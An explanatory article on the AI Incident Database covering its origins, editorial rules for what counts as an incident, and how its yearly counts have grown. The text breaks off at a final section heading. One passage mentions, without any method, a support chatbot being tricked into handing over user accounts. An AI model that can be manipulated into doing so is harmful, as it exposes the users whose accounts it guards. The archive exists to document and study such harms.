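# The AI Incident Database: what it counts as an incident and how its counts have grown

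## What is the AI Incident Database, and how does a report get into it?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a free, searchable public archive of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. It consists mostly of news articles, which editors file under a numbered record of the event each one describes. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began the collection in late 2018 and opened it to the public in November 2020 with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil society groups. Another nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs it today.

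By May 2026 the archive held 6,173 articles and other documents, the number in the title of McGregor's talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). A month later, in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he called the archive "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world". That is a demanding role for a collection made up mostly of press articles, and how well the archive can fill it depends on how articles are added.

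### Aviation records, software flaws and a spreadsheet

McGregor modelled the archive on two older ones, including the aviation industry's record of its failures, which it uses to improve safety. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), he argued that AI developers had no such record, so companies kept making the same mistakes in designing, building and deploying their systems. In *When AI Systems Fail*, Partnership on AI's launch announcement, he credited decades of improvements made in response to incidents with an eightfold fall in aviation deaths since 1970.

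Aviation also supplied the word "incident", but the AIID uses it for both harm and near harm. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of one. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns someone. Speaking at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in May 2026, McGregor explained why he had rejected other terms. "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" leave out intentional harm, "vulnerability" and "hazard" do not name events, and "crash" and "recall" are too specific.

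The other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), a public register of software security flaws that had more than 141,000 entries at the time. CVE gives each flaw a number so that everyone who discusses it can refer to it the same way, and the AIID numbers its incidents for the same reason. For example, a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation can look up Incident 72 and cite it to colleagues by number. In that incident, software translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them", and police arrested him.

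The project started as what McGregor calls "a humble spreadsheet". Some people who already had their own lists gave them to the new archive, including Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville; Catherine Olsson, formerly of Google Brain; Patrick Hall, who now sits on the Collaborative's board; and a team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

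### The first thousand reports

The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how the first reports were collected. Yampolskiy and Olsson assembled an initial set of links. Sam Yoon, a contract research assistant for the Partnership on AI, drew keywords from them and searched Google. He read the promising links on the first three pages of results and added those that had good information about the event. He also added other incidents he came across. He left out results that were hypothetical or academic, or that involved no real harm. The archive held more than 1,000 reports at launch.

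This is a sensible way to fill an empty archive quickly, but it produces a biased sample. Keywords drawn from known cases tend to find similar cases, and the first three pages of search results favour stories that many people have already read.

The AIID could only collect events notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover, because AI had no equivalent of the US law that obliges the aviation industry to report accidents and incidents to the Federal Aviation Administration. According to the methodology page, readers should therefore treat the contents as "public incidents", not as all the incidents known across the industry. A failure that a company noticed, fixed and never disclosed cannot enter the database unless somebody leaks it or sues.

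The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require reports to the authorities in the most serious cases, though McGregor wrote in June 2026 that the infrastructure to collect and distribute such data at scale did not yet exist. He had hoped that companies and governments would build their own databases and share them, but eight years later they mostly had not. He blames liability law, because a company's detailed record of how its product hurt someone could become evidence against it in a lawsuit. The AI Incident Database therefore still depends largely on what journalists, courts and regulators make public.

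### One incident, many reports

A *report* in the AIID is a source document, usually a news article. An *incident* is the record that editors write to define and summarise one event, and it can include any number of reports. For example, Incident 3 covers the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people after an automatic flight-control function repeatedly pushed the aircraft's noses down. The record had 18 reports in 2020, so the same events count as two crashes, one incident or 18 reports. It is easy to mistake the number of reports for the number of events, which in this case would be a large overcount.

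Incidents are numbered in the order they were added to the database. The Boeing crashes are number 3 because they were added early, and a ten-year-old event added today would get a high number.

The database keeps multiple reports of the same incident because accounts differ. In Incident 2, a machine punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. According to one headline, 54 workers needed treatment; according to another, 24 went to hospital. A reader with both articles can see how these figures can both be true. The editors' summary uses the figure of 24.

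A snapshot of the whole database from October 2024 contained 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, or nearly five reports per incident. The number varies widely, from dozens of articles about a famous case to perhaps a single local story about an obscure one.

### Who has run it

The Partnership on AI was the first institution to host the project, but its public involvement was brief. Its *AI Incident Database* page lists two posts, the launch announcement of 18 November 2020 and a follow-up from January 2021. The follow-up, *Tracking When AI Systems Fail*, describes the archive as under the stewardship of a representative (McGregor) of the XPRIZE Foundation, one of the Partnership's member organisations.

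The Responsible AI Collaborative took over the database in 2022. Its recruitment notice of 29 March, *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (2022), ties the new organisation to a fivefold increase in funding, which allowed it to hire. McGregor has since said that "Collaborative" was meant to signal that many parties would collect and share incident data. Schwartz (2022) reported in *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting* that the organisation had its full staff by 12 July, with seven people and an executive director spread over California, Rhode Island, Uruguay and Vietnam. Four of them were engineers. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended $100,000 for maintaining the database, and the Mozilla Foundation included the Collaborative in the 2023 cohort of its technology fund.

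In February 2024, the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, took on development of the software, while the Collaborative remained steward of the data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024). As of mid-2026, the database's *About* page lists the four engineers from 2022 under DSRI. It lists only two incident editors, executive director McGregor and lead editor Daniel Atherton.

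The database is short of money, and in January 2026 McGregor published an appeal for sponsors, *Funding the AIID* (2026). More than 400,000 people used the site in 2025, and in November alone it sent out enough data for nearly 80,000 downloads of the complete database. In December, traffic exceeded its servers' free capacity. McGregor doubted that philanthropy suits the routine upkeep of a database, and he turned to firms that sell governance, risk and compliance services, starting with a one-year trial led by one such firm, Trustible. Sponsors get early access to incident data and "direct input into the development of the database". Such firms benefit when AI harm looks large and well documented, so the arrangement is worth monitoring, although nothing suggests that it has affected what the editors accept.

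### From submission to record

Anyone can submit a report, and since 2022 they have been able to do so in any of 133 languages (McGregor, 2022, *AI Incident Database System Updates and Recent Developments*). The project asks people to submit an event even if they doubt that it qualifies, because it aims to develop shared criteria by working through public submissions. Borderline cases have therefore helped define those criteria. For example, when a joke picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket fooled thousands of people in 2023, staff and volunteers had to debate whether satire could count as harm.

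*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), whose second version appeared on 1 October, describes the current procedure. Its basic rule is to enter the source first and then create or update the incident it supports.

On the full submission form, the submitter enters the source's web address, title, authors, publication date, retrieval date, and complete text without advertisements and menus. A button can fetch much of this automatically, but editors are supposed to check the result against the original. The submitter must also judge whether the source describes an incident or an *issue*, meaning a hazard that has not yet led to a qualifying event. If the source concerns the same event as an existing incident, the submitter enters that incident's number, and otherwise leaves the field blank. The submitter also proposes a date for the event itself,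 which can be years before the article was published.

Submissions wait in a queue until an editor resolves them. The editor decides whether the event qualifies and checks whether the archive already has it. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to search the incident summaries and the lists of companies and people involved, and to try system names, locations, court case names and distinctive phrases from the article. A second outlet's story about the same event goes under the existing incident number, as does a later lawsuit or regulator's notice. For example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and an agency then investigates, the database counts one incident. If it is unclear whether a report belongs to an existing incident, the submitter should keep the report and ask for editorial review rather than guess.

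For a new event the editor then writes the incident record.

| Field | What the editor enters |
|---|---|
| Title | A short past-tense statement of the harm, with "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts are unproven |
| Incident date | The day of the event; failing that, the day harm first occurred; publication date only as a last resort |
| Description | One neutral paragraph of about 500 characters on the event, the part AI played and who suffered |
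| Developer | Whoever built, trained or supplied the system |
| Deployer | Whoever chose to operate or use it, including a fraudster |
| Harmed or nearly harmed parties | The narrowest accurate group, with individual names only where they matter |
| Implicated systems | The product or model if known, and a general class such as "chatbots" |
| Editor's note | Optional: an unusual date, a doubtful boundary, a later development |

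Before publishing, the editor runs a check that should take about a minute. The editor confirms that the title, author, date and text match the source, and that a follow-up article hasn't been treated as a new event. The editor also checks that the report describes a specific event, that the harm probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI, and that it amounts to more than ordinary annoyance. A longer final checklist adds, among other things, that the first source must be public and reliable and that someone who knows nothing of the story should be able to follow the title. Editors who use AI tools for research must open every source the tools cite.

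These checks compare the record with its sources but do not establish that the sources are right. Atherton and McGregor say that the archive records publicly documented allegations and does not independently judge whether every factual claim is true. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, an editor may revise, reclassify or remove the record.

### Can software do the matching?

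Mistakes in the search for an existing record change the totals. A missed duplicate counts as an extra incident, and a new event filed under an old number isn't counted. The search is also slow work for two people. Schwartz mentioned plans to automate it as early as July 2022, and by that December the site could suggest incidents with similar wording.

In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested how well a program could match reports to existing incidents. They took the October 2024 snapshot, with issues removed, and used 75 per cent of the data for training, 12.5 per cent for tuning and 12.5 per cent (475 reports) for the final test. For each test report, the program ranked the existing incidents from most to least likely match.

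The best method used a sentence transformer, a language model that turns a passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program combined the title and text of the report into one passage, did the same with the title and description of every incident, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The correct incident was among the top three for 98.2 per cent of test reports, compared with 58.4 per cent for BM25, a standard method that scores shared words. When the sentence transformer used only titles, its result fell to 77.2 per cent, so the full text that submitters paste into the form makes the matching more accurate.

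Russo and colleagues also retrained the model on growing slices of the data, in order of reporting date. Top-three accuracy did not rise steadily, although they concluded that more data steadily helps. It went from 92.1 per cent to 94.0, dropped to 88.3, and then levelled off at 95.3. Accuracy in the mid-nineties seems a safer expectation than 98 per cent.

Even that would make a very useful shortlist, but the test leaves out the harder part of the editor's task, which is deciding whether an event is new. Every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the archive, and a ranking puts some incident first even when none matches. The test may also have been easier than real editing, because editors write an incident's description after reading its reports, probably including the tested report in some cases. Russo and colleagues did not try the system in live editing and name that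 as a next step. Under the October 2026 guide, editors still search by hand.

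## What counts as an AI incident, and what is turned away?

When the archive opened in November 2020, the people behind it described incidents very broadly. The Partnership on AI introduced it as a collection of cases in which intelligent systems had "caused safety, fairness, or other real-world problems", which could include almost anything. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor equated incidents with real-world failures of such systems, a definition that leaves out intentional harm.

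Two years later, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a tighter definition: "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." A mere problem no longer qualifies, but deliberate misuse does, and the AI only has to play a part in the harm. By 2024 the editors had added "to people, property, or the environment" after "event" (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). Version 2 of the editors' guide (Atherton and McGregor, 1 October 2026) repeats that definition word for word.

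Most of what is new in Version 2 is in the rules for particular kinds of case, rather than in the definition. The project chose this approach because computer scientists and philosophers have never agreed on what AI is. The database's page *Defining an "AI Incident"* describes "adaptive criteria", under which editors accept or reject reports using a growing set of rules. This is practical, but it lets editors change what the database accepts without changing the definition.

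### Five questions

Atherton and McGregor break the decision into five questions. The editor first asks whether there is a specific event, either a single occurrence or a traceable series. In a December 2022 blog post with the same title as their paper, McGregor and colleagues called the definition "eventy" and gave three examples of stories that fail it. One reported that China had developed an AI "prosecutor", which had not yet harmed anyone. Another warned about deepfakes in online relationships without describing a case. The third described research in which slight changes to street signs fooled machine-learning software, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

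Next, the editor looks for an identifiable AI system. The source doesn't have to name the model, but it must establish that some AI capability was involved, and a company's use of the label "AI" is not enough. Atherton and McGregor interpret this requirement generously. Prediction, classification and pattern recognition all count, and the system can include the sensors, databases, human operators and office routines around a model.

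The third question is whether the AI helped to cause the harm. The editor applies a but-for test, asking whether substantially the same harm would probably have occurred without the system's action, output or omission. If so, the event stays out. For example, a company might collect employee data for an AI project and then expose it through badly set access controls. This is not an AI incident, because the same mistake would have exposed the data whatever the company wanted it for. However, the AI need not be the main cause, and nobody needs to have proved a defect or a breach of the law. A scam that uses a cloned voice can pass the test even though most of the blame lies with the scammer.

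The but-for test requires judging what would have happened without the AI. Nobody can observe that, and Paeth and colleagues concede that the answer may be unattainable. The result depends heavily on how an editor reads "substantially the same way". Fraudsters impersonated relatives by telephone long before voice cloning, so a strict editor could argue that many of today's scams would have happened anyway.

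The fourth question is about harm or near harm. Atherton and McGregor count injury, psychological harm, financial loss, damage to property or reputation, interference with civil liberties, institutional and political harm, and environmental damage as harm. The threshold is low enough that an unjustified account suspension or a faulty court filing that somebody later corrected can qualify, but annoyance at a product that doesn't work cannot.

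Finally, at least one source must support the essentials of the event, and the editor must be able to express any doubts without turning the record into speculation. The word "alleged" matters here because, as McGregor and colleagues wrote in 2022, the decision in most cases depends on whether someone is alleging that the event meets the criteria. Editors can therefore record an event without waiting for a court or an engineer to establish what happened, which could take years.

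### Same behaviour, different result

In several of the guide's examples the AI does the same thing twice, and only what happens next decides whether there is an incident.

If a lawyer's AI tool invents a court citation and the lawyer files it, that is an incident, because it burdens the court and the parties. An invented citation that the lawyer catches in a private draft is normally a product error or an issue.

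Near harms count as incidents. Atherton and McGregor define a near harm as a chain of events that could readily have produced harm had an external factor not prevented it. A worker who cuts the power to a dangerously moving robot is an external factor, as is a bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer. A built-in safeguard that works as designed is not, so the event usually doesn't count if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The distinction is sensible, since a machine that stops itself has in a sense worked. But near harms that people prevent must be badly under-recorded, because the public hears about them only if the worker or the bank employee tells someone.

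The database treats security flaws similarly. A researcher who shows that a support chatbot could be tricked into handing over accounts has found an issue, while an attacker who uses the trick to take over someone's account has caused an incident. A failed attack can count as near harm if it had a real target, harm was credible, and an outside intervention, a failed step or some independent circumstance prevented that harm. Editors are not supposed to record every blocked probe.

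An event that affects many people must still cause harm to count as an incident. If a chatbot service goes down and thousands of people complain, the database excludes the outage unless it had a serious effect, such as interrupting emergency care or causing material financial loss. It also excludes clearly labelled satire unless there is evidence that it deceived or harmed someone. The joke picture of Pope Francis did deceive people, but an editor would still have to identify whom it harmed.

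All of these exclusions are presumptions, so a source that editors would normally reject can still qualify if it documents a concrete event that passes the tests for cause and harm.

### Issues and variants

By late 2022, the review queue held a backlog of submissions that failed the incident criteria but seemed worth keeping. McGregor and colleagues proposed a category for them, the *issue*. They borrowed the idea from computer security, where a vulnerability, such as a known weakness in a web server's software, should be fixed without waiting for an exposure, such as an actual leak of private data.

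Their main example was facial recognition at checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about systems that Israeli security forces used on Palestinians, but the editors knew of no misidentification. They could wait for one, or they could treat the system's existence as an infringement of Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination, which would make it an incident immediately. The second option might not pass the but-for test, because human guards might go on imposing the same harms without the cameras. Filing the reports as issues kept them in the database without deciding whether they described an incident. McGregor and colleagues also thought that, in countries that punish companies for hiding incidents, a category that doesn't presume an incident could encourage companies to disclose first and sort out the classification later.

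Version 2 supports the rights argument somewhat more, because it lists interference with civil liberties as a harm and adds privacy to the interests an incident can damage. For ongoing surveillance, though, editors still look for a bounded deployment and traceable decisions.

In the 2022 paper, McGregor and colleagues then consider the opposite case, in which people report every mistake the cameras make. Writing an incident for each would quickly overwhelm the editors. Instead, the first misidentification would become the incident and each later one a *variant* of it, since the system, technical failing, harm and harmed population are the same. To keep every event citable, they proposed identifiers of the form NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#, where the namespace is the authority that issued the number. At the time the only namespace was "AIID", but they expected others, such as country codes.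 AIID:72.3 would be variant 3 of Incident 72, and a plain 72 would still mean the original event.

### One record or many?

Version 2 loosened the test for variants slightly, requiring "substantially similar" causes where the 2022 definition required the same ones. Under this test and the rules on follow-up reports and campaigns, editors have the following choices.

| What the source describes | What the editor normally does |
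|---|---|
| The same event, with more victims, corrected figures, a lawsuit or a regulator's findings | Adds a report to the existing incident |
| A distinct event with the same system and substantially similar causes and harms | Considers recording a variant |
| An event that differs meaningfully in its actors, system, mechanism, setting or harm | Creates a new incident, linked to the old one if useful |
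| A bounded campaign that includes an event with its own useful date, victim or consequence | May keep one record for the campaign and another for the event, and links them |
| A pattern with no identifiable events | Files an issue |

Disinformation shows why campaigns need their own rule. The archive has one record for Kremlin-linked groups' alleged use of generative AI to spread disinformation in Latin America and another for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. According to Paeth and colleagues, journalists often merge such episodes into larger stories and omit the details editors would need to separate them. The guide allows records for both campaigns and single episodes, but it warns editors not to create one for every post, image or target just to increase the number of records.

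An invented case shows how much discretion these rules leave editors. Suppose a faulty tax-advice chatbot tells people they don't need to file a certain form, and tax offices fine 1,000 of them. If a newspaper reports the whole affair, the editor treats it as one bounded episode and records one incident. A later class action counts as another report on that incident. If local papers instead report the victims one by one, the editor can record the first case as the incident and the other 999 as its variants, which still makes one incident.

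But if the victims live in ten countries and each country's regulator responds differently, an editor could reasonably write ten incidents, because Atherton and McGregor let editors create new incidents where variants would obscure distinct locations or institutional responses. Editors following the guide also prefer separate incidents within a series when distinct victims or dates are independently documented and useful for retrieval. An editor who applied this literally to 1,000 well-documented victims could write 1,000 incidents. If the only source is a survey which estimates that about 1,000 people paid fines, without identifying any of them, the affair is an issue and adds no incidents.

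The chatbot did the same damage every time. The database probably counts these cases as one incident or a handful, because two editors do the work, but the number depends on how journalists covered the story and which rule the editor thought more important.

Whether cases are grouped as variants also depends on what is known about the software. A variant must involve the same system, and when the system is unknown, Atherton and McGregor usually prefer to link related incidents instead. Lawyers who file invented citations don't always disclose which tool they used. Editors then can't safely group the cases as variants, so each is likely to get its own incident number, which can increase the count.

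### Harms without clear edges

Some of the most serious cases clearly fit the definition but are hard to turn into records. Incident 101 is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not say exactly when the algorithm entered the decision process. The harm also had no clear end, since many children went into foster care and families suffered severe financial burdens. The database records the scandal as one incident, although what happened to each family could also count as a separate incident.

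Repeated harms are also hard to separate into incidents, because reports often lack detail. With enough detail, editors can distinguish a case in which a Tesla allegedly braked suddenly and caused a pile-up in a tunnel from one in which Tesla's Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Paeth and colleagues cite Incident 711, about a US investigation of Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, as an example of reporting that groups crashes together without a way to tell them apart. Chatbots make this problem worse, because even a small error rate across millions of users can affect thousands of people.

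Harm to society at large may have no identifiable victim. In Incident 348, YouTube allegedly recommended more content about election fraud to users who already doubted an election's result than to those who didn't. It is unclear whether this harmed any particular viewer. Paeth and colleagues argue that it endangered society, if one accepts that polarised political debate is itself a harm. The AIID records such cases but acknowledges that they are among the hardest to compare with others.

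Version 2 looks stricter on this point. A source that reports only a statistical disparity, with no identifiable events, should now be recorded as an issue rather than an incident. If the sources for Incident 348 contain nothing more, it might not be accepted as an incident today. The new guide applies by default to new and actively revised records, while broad changes to older ones have to wait for planned clean-ups, so the archive contains decisions made under different rules.

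### How the OECD and the EU draw the line

AI incidents still had no consensus definition in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). That paper, like the AIID, treats near misses as incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, does not. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't is a *hazard*. The robot that a worker switches off is therefore an incident in the AIID and a hazard for the OECD.

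The OECD's definition is also wider in that it covers development. If training a model on proprietary material infringes copyright, it could be an incident before anyone uses the model. In the AIID, collecting training data isn't enough by itself to count as an incident.

Kevin Paeth did initial research and drafting for the OECD report, and McGregor gave feedback on it. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues expected "hazard" to become the dominant term and planned to bring the AIID's issues into line with it, but Version 2 still uses "issue" and counts near harms as incidents.

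The OECD also applies its definitions differently. Its news monitor uses language models for the sorting that human editors do at the AIID, as the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains. The models classify each event and then the articles about it, and the event gets the label given to the majority of the articles. If the models label two of three articles as describing a hazard, the event is classified as a hazard. Totals from the two databases are not comparable, even when both draw on the same news.

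The EU AI Act's "serious incident" is much narrower. In the wording quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

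A near miss does not qualify, and most false citations in court probably wouldn't either. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined.

The reports would also come from companies, which would have to report events that journalists might never hear about. Under Article 73 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must notify national authorities once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure.

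That will take time, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73, which requires reporting on high-risk systems, is in a different chapter, but it can have little effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

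## How many incidents and reports has it recorded each year?

The most widely quoted totals for the AIID, 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, come from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on AI. Editors keep adding records of old events, so a year's total continues to rise after the year ends. By the end of July 2026, the total for 2025 was probably about 400.

### Which date decides the year

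Every incident has three dates: the day of the event, the day of the first report about it, and the day an editor created the record. These dates can be years apart. In June 2021, for example, police in Maryland wrongfully arrested a woman, allegedly because they relied on a facial recognition lead. The *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026) lists her case as Incident 1476, a record created in those months. The yearly series in the AI Index counts incidents by the date of the event, so the arrest counts towards 2021, whereas a count by the date of the record would put it in 2026.

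The AIID calls the date of the event the incident date. It isn't always known, so Atherton and McGregor give editors six options, in order of preference:

1. the day the harmful event occurred
2. the day harm first occurred, if the episode was ongoing
3. the earliest identifiable event in a bounded series
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, with an explanation in the editor's notes
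5. the first public report of harm
6. the publication date of the source the editor used to set up the record

Under these rules, an incident can be counted in a different year from the harm it caused. A fraud that ran from 2020 to 2025 and has a single record counts once, in 2020, even if most of the victims lost their money later. If a lawsuit filed in 2026 concerns an event that nobody can date, the incident counts towards 2026, although the harm may have happened much earlier.

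Some dates are also rough. Incident 1509, in which a man in Somerset lost £140,000 to a deepfake investment scam, is dated 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder. A few records in Atherton's list, including Incident 1552 (a fatal crash in Texas), have no date, so a yearly count has to leave them out.

### Incidents by year of event

The AI Index did not always use the AIID. Stanford HAI's *Technical AI Ethics* (2023), a chapter of that year's edition, used AIAAIC, a separate public collection of "incidents and controversies" involving AI, algorithms and automation. The chapter reported a 26-fold rise in these since 2012. The chart website Our World in Data used the same collection for its earlier series, *Number Of AI Incidents And Controversies, 2012–2021*.

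In the 2024 edition, which switched from AIAAIC to the AIID, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024) found that incidents had grown more than twentyfold since 2013 and mentioned AIAAIC only in a footnote. This does not confirm the earlier 26-fold rise, and joining the two series would be a mistake, because they come from different databases and cover different years. They are easy to confuse because the current chart, Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), uses AIID data but keeps AIAAIC's term "controversies" in its title.

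Since then, the chart in each edition of the AI Index has shown a number only for the latest year. Our World in Data offers its series as a download. An asterisk in the table below marks a figure calculated from a growth rate in the text. For example, Reuel reported a 32.3 per cent rise to 123 incidents in 2023, which implies 123 / 1.323, or about 93, in 2022.

The last column gives counts that others made from the AIID. They are from Surfshark (2023), which sells privacy software; *When AI goes wrong* (2025), an article in the Emirati newspaper The National; and the news site Cybernews, whose count TechRound (2026) reported.

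| Year of event | AI Index 2024 | AI Index 2025 | AI Index 2026 | Other counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | 6 at most in 2013* | | under 100 a year | under 10 a year (Surfshark, June 2023) |
| 2015–2021 | | | under 100 a year | |
| 2022 | about 93* | | | 91 (Surfshark, June 2023) |
| 2023 | 123 | about 149* | | 121 (Surfshark, after the year ended) |
| 2024 | | 233 | 233 | 265 (The National, July 2025) |
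| 2025 | | | 362 | 346 (Cybernews) |

These are all counts of incidents, although they are sometimes described as counts of reports. Reuel (2025), in *Responsible AI*, gives the figure of 233 under a heading about the continuing increase in "AI incident reports", but the AIID added far more than 233 reports in 2024.

### Past years keep growing

The count for a year can keep rising after the year ends. For 2023, Surfshark counted 121 incidents soon after the year ended, and the 2024 edition of the AI Index listed 123. A year later, Reuel described the 233 incidents of 2024 as a 56.4 per cent increase, which implies about 149 for 2023 (233 / 1.564). Editors had therefore added about 26 incidents to 2023, about a fifth of the 123 first listed in the AI Index.

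The total for 2024 also rose, from the 233 that the AI Index published in spring 2025 to 265 by 2 July 2025, according to The National. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) still uses the original 233 when comparing 2024 with 2025, which had 362 incidents. It keeps the AIID as its main source partly because of the database's "stable incident records", but warns in a footnote on the same page that the numbers for previous years are continually updated.

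The growth rates from the 2025 and 2026 editions are hard to compare because only the first is measured from a revised total. The 2025 edition's rise of 56 per cent is from a revised total for 2023 to a new total for 2024. The 2026 edition's figures give a rise of 55 per cent, from an unrevised total for 2024 to a new total for 2025. The similar rates therefore don't by themselves show that growth was steady.

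The rate of growth in recorded incidents slowed in 2025, whether the earlier year's total is the one first published or a later revision. Using the totals the AI Index first published for each year, incidents rose by 89 per cent in 2024 (from 123 to 233) and by 55 per cent in 2025 (from 233 to 362). Using the revised total for the earlier year, they rose by 56 per cent in 2024 and by about 37 per cent in 2025 (from 265 to 362), assuming that The National also counted by incident date. I trust the first-published totals more, because they give each year about the same time to collect late additions.

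 That only holds if editors work at a similar pace each year, though.

Counts made partway through a year are even less reliable. The National found 163 incidents halfway through 2025, a pace of about 325 for the year. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October, and it ended the year well above 325.

Timing probably also explains why Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025, 16 fewer than the AI Index. The *AI Incident Roundup* for November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, 2026) lists all 108 new records with their dates, in the order editors added them. The first record of a 2026 event is Incident 1328, dated 3 January. Editors added 17 more records of 2025 events after it, so anyone who counted in the first days of January would have missed roughly that many.

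The figure of 362 incidents for 2025, which the AI Index published in April 2026, is also out of date. Between May and July, editors added at least 37 more incidents dated 2025. That brings the year's total to at least 399, unless editors have since merged, removed or redated some of its records.

### New records each quarter

Atherton's round-ups also show how fast the database is growing, regardless of when the events happened. The table includes his round-ups for August to October 2025 and February to April 2026.

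| Period in which editors added the records | Incident IDs | Number of new IDs |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |

That makes 466 new IDs in twelve months. The pace was nearly flat for three quarters, then jumped by more than a third. Before those twelve months, the pace was similar to that of the first three quarters. The AI Incident Database added "over sixty" incidents in June and July 2025, according to its blog, or at least 90 a quarter. IDs had already passed 1618 when Atherton published the latest of these round-ups on 11 August 2026, because editors had processed several late-July events after his cutoff.

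These quarterly figures count records added, so they don't show how many events happened in each quarter. Of the 108 records added between November 2025 and January 2026, 62 have dates within those three months, 45 have earlier dates and one has no date. Twelve of the earlier events happened before 2025, including one in February 2020, when India's governing party used deepfake videos of a politician in the Delhi election. Adding those twelve raised the totals for 2020, 2023 and 2024.

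The highest ID can also exceed the number of incidents. When editors find that two records describe the same event, they merge them and redirect the retired number to the surviving record. They may also remove a record. They don't renumber the remaining records, which leaves gaps in the sequence. The gaps seem to appear some time after the IDs are assigned, since the incidents in Atherton's thematic groups for February to April and May to July 2026 add up to exactly the number of IDs in each period's range.

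### Running totals and reports per incident

The AI Index does not give yearly counts of reports, but totals from different dates show roughly how quickly reports have accumulated. For 2026, the table uses the highest ID at the end of January and at the end of April instead of an incident count.

| Date | Incidents | Reports | Reports per incident (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | | over 1,000 | |
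| November 2022 | over 300 | over 2,000 | 6.7 |
| September 2024 | over 750 | over 3,300 | 4.4 |
| October 2024 | 815 | 3,805 | 4.7 |
| 13 January 2025 | 874 | | |
| January 2026 | about 1,361 | over 5,000 | at least 3.7 |
| May 2026 | about 1,470 | 6,173 | 4.2 |

The database gained about 500 reports a year from November 2020 to November 2022, about 900 a year from then to October 2024, and about 1,500 a year from then to May 2026. These rates are based on when reports were added to the database, and many of the articles are older, so the rates don't measure how much the press wrote about AI harm each year.

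Most of the ratios are rough because "over 300" and "over 2,000" are only minimums. The October 2024 ratio is the most reliable because it comes from exact counts in the snapshot that Russo and colleagues used. The January 2026 ratio is probably too low. McGregor wrote that month that there were "over 5,000" reports, and the total was 6,173 by May, although editors had added only 109 incidents from February to April. At about four reports each, those incidents would explain less than half of the difference. Either the January total was well above 5,000, or editors attached hundreds of new articles to old incidents.

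The average number of reports per incident has clearly fallen since 2022. Between October 2024 and May 2026, the archive gained about 2,370 reports and about 650 incidents, or 3.6 reports for each new incident. The new incidents must actually average fewer than that, because some of the reports concern older incidents. Over this period, the total number of reports grew by about 60 per cent, while the number of incidents grew by about 80 per cent.

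### Issues and variants

Neither issues nor variants count towards the incident totals, because neither gets a new incident ID.

The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page lists a chart of incidents and reports over time and another of the lag between an event and its first report, but no yearly series for issues or variants. Researchers could count the issues themselves from the downloadable snapshots, which include them; Russo and colleagues had to remove the issues before their test. The total of 6,173 reports may also include articles about issues, in which case the true number of reports per incident in May 2026 was slightly below 4.2.

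## Why have the counts risen?

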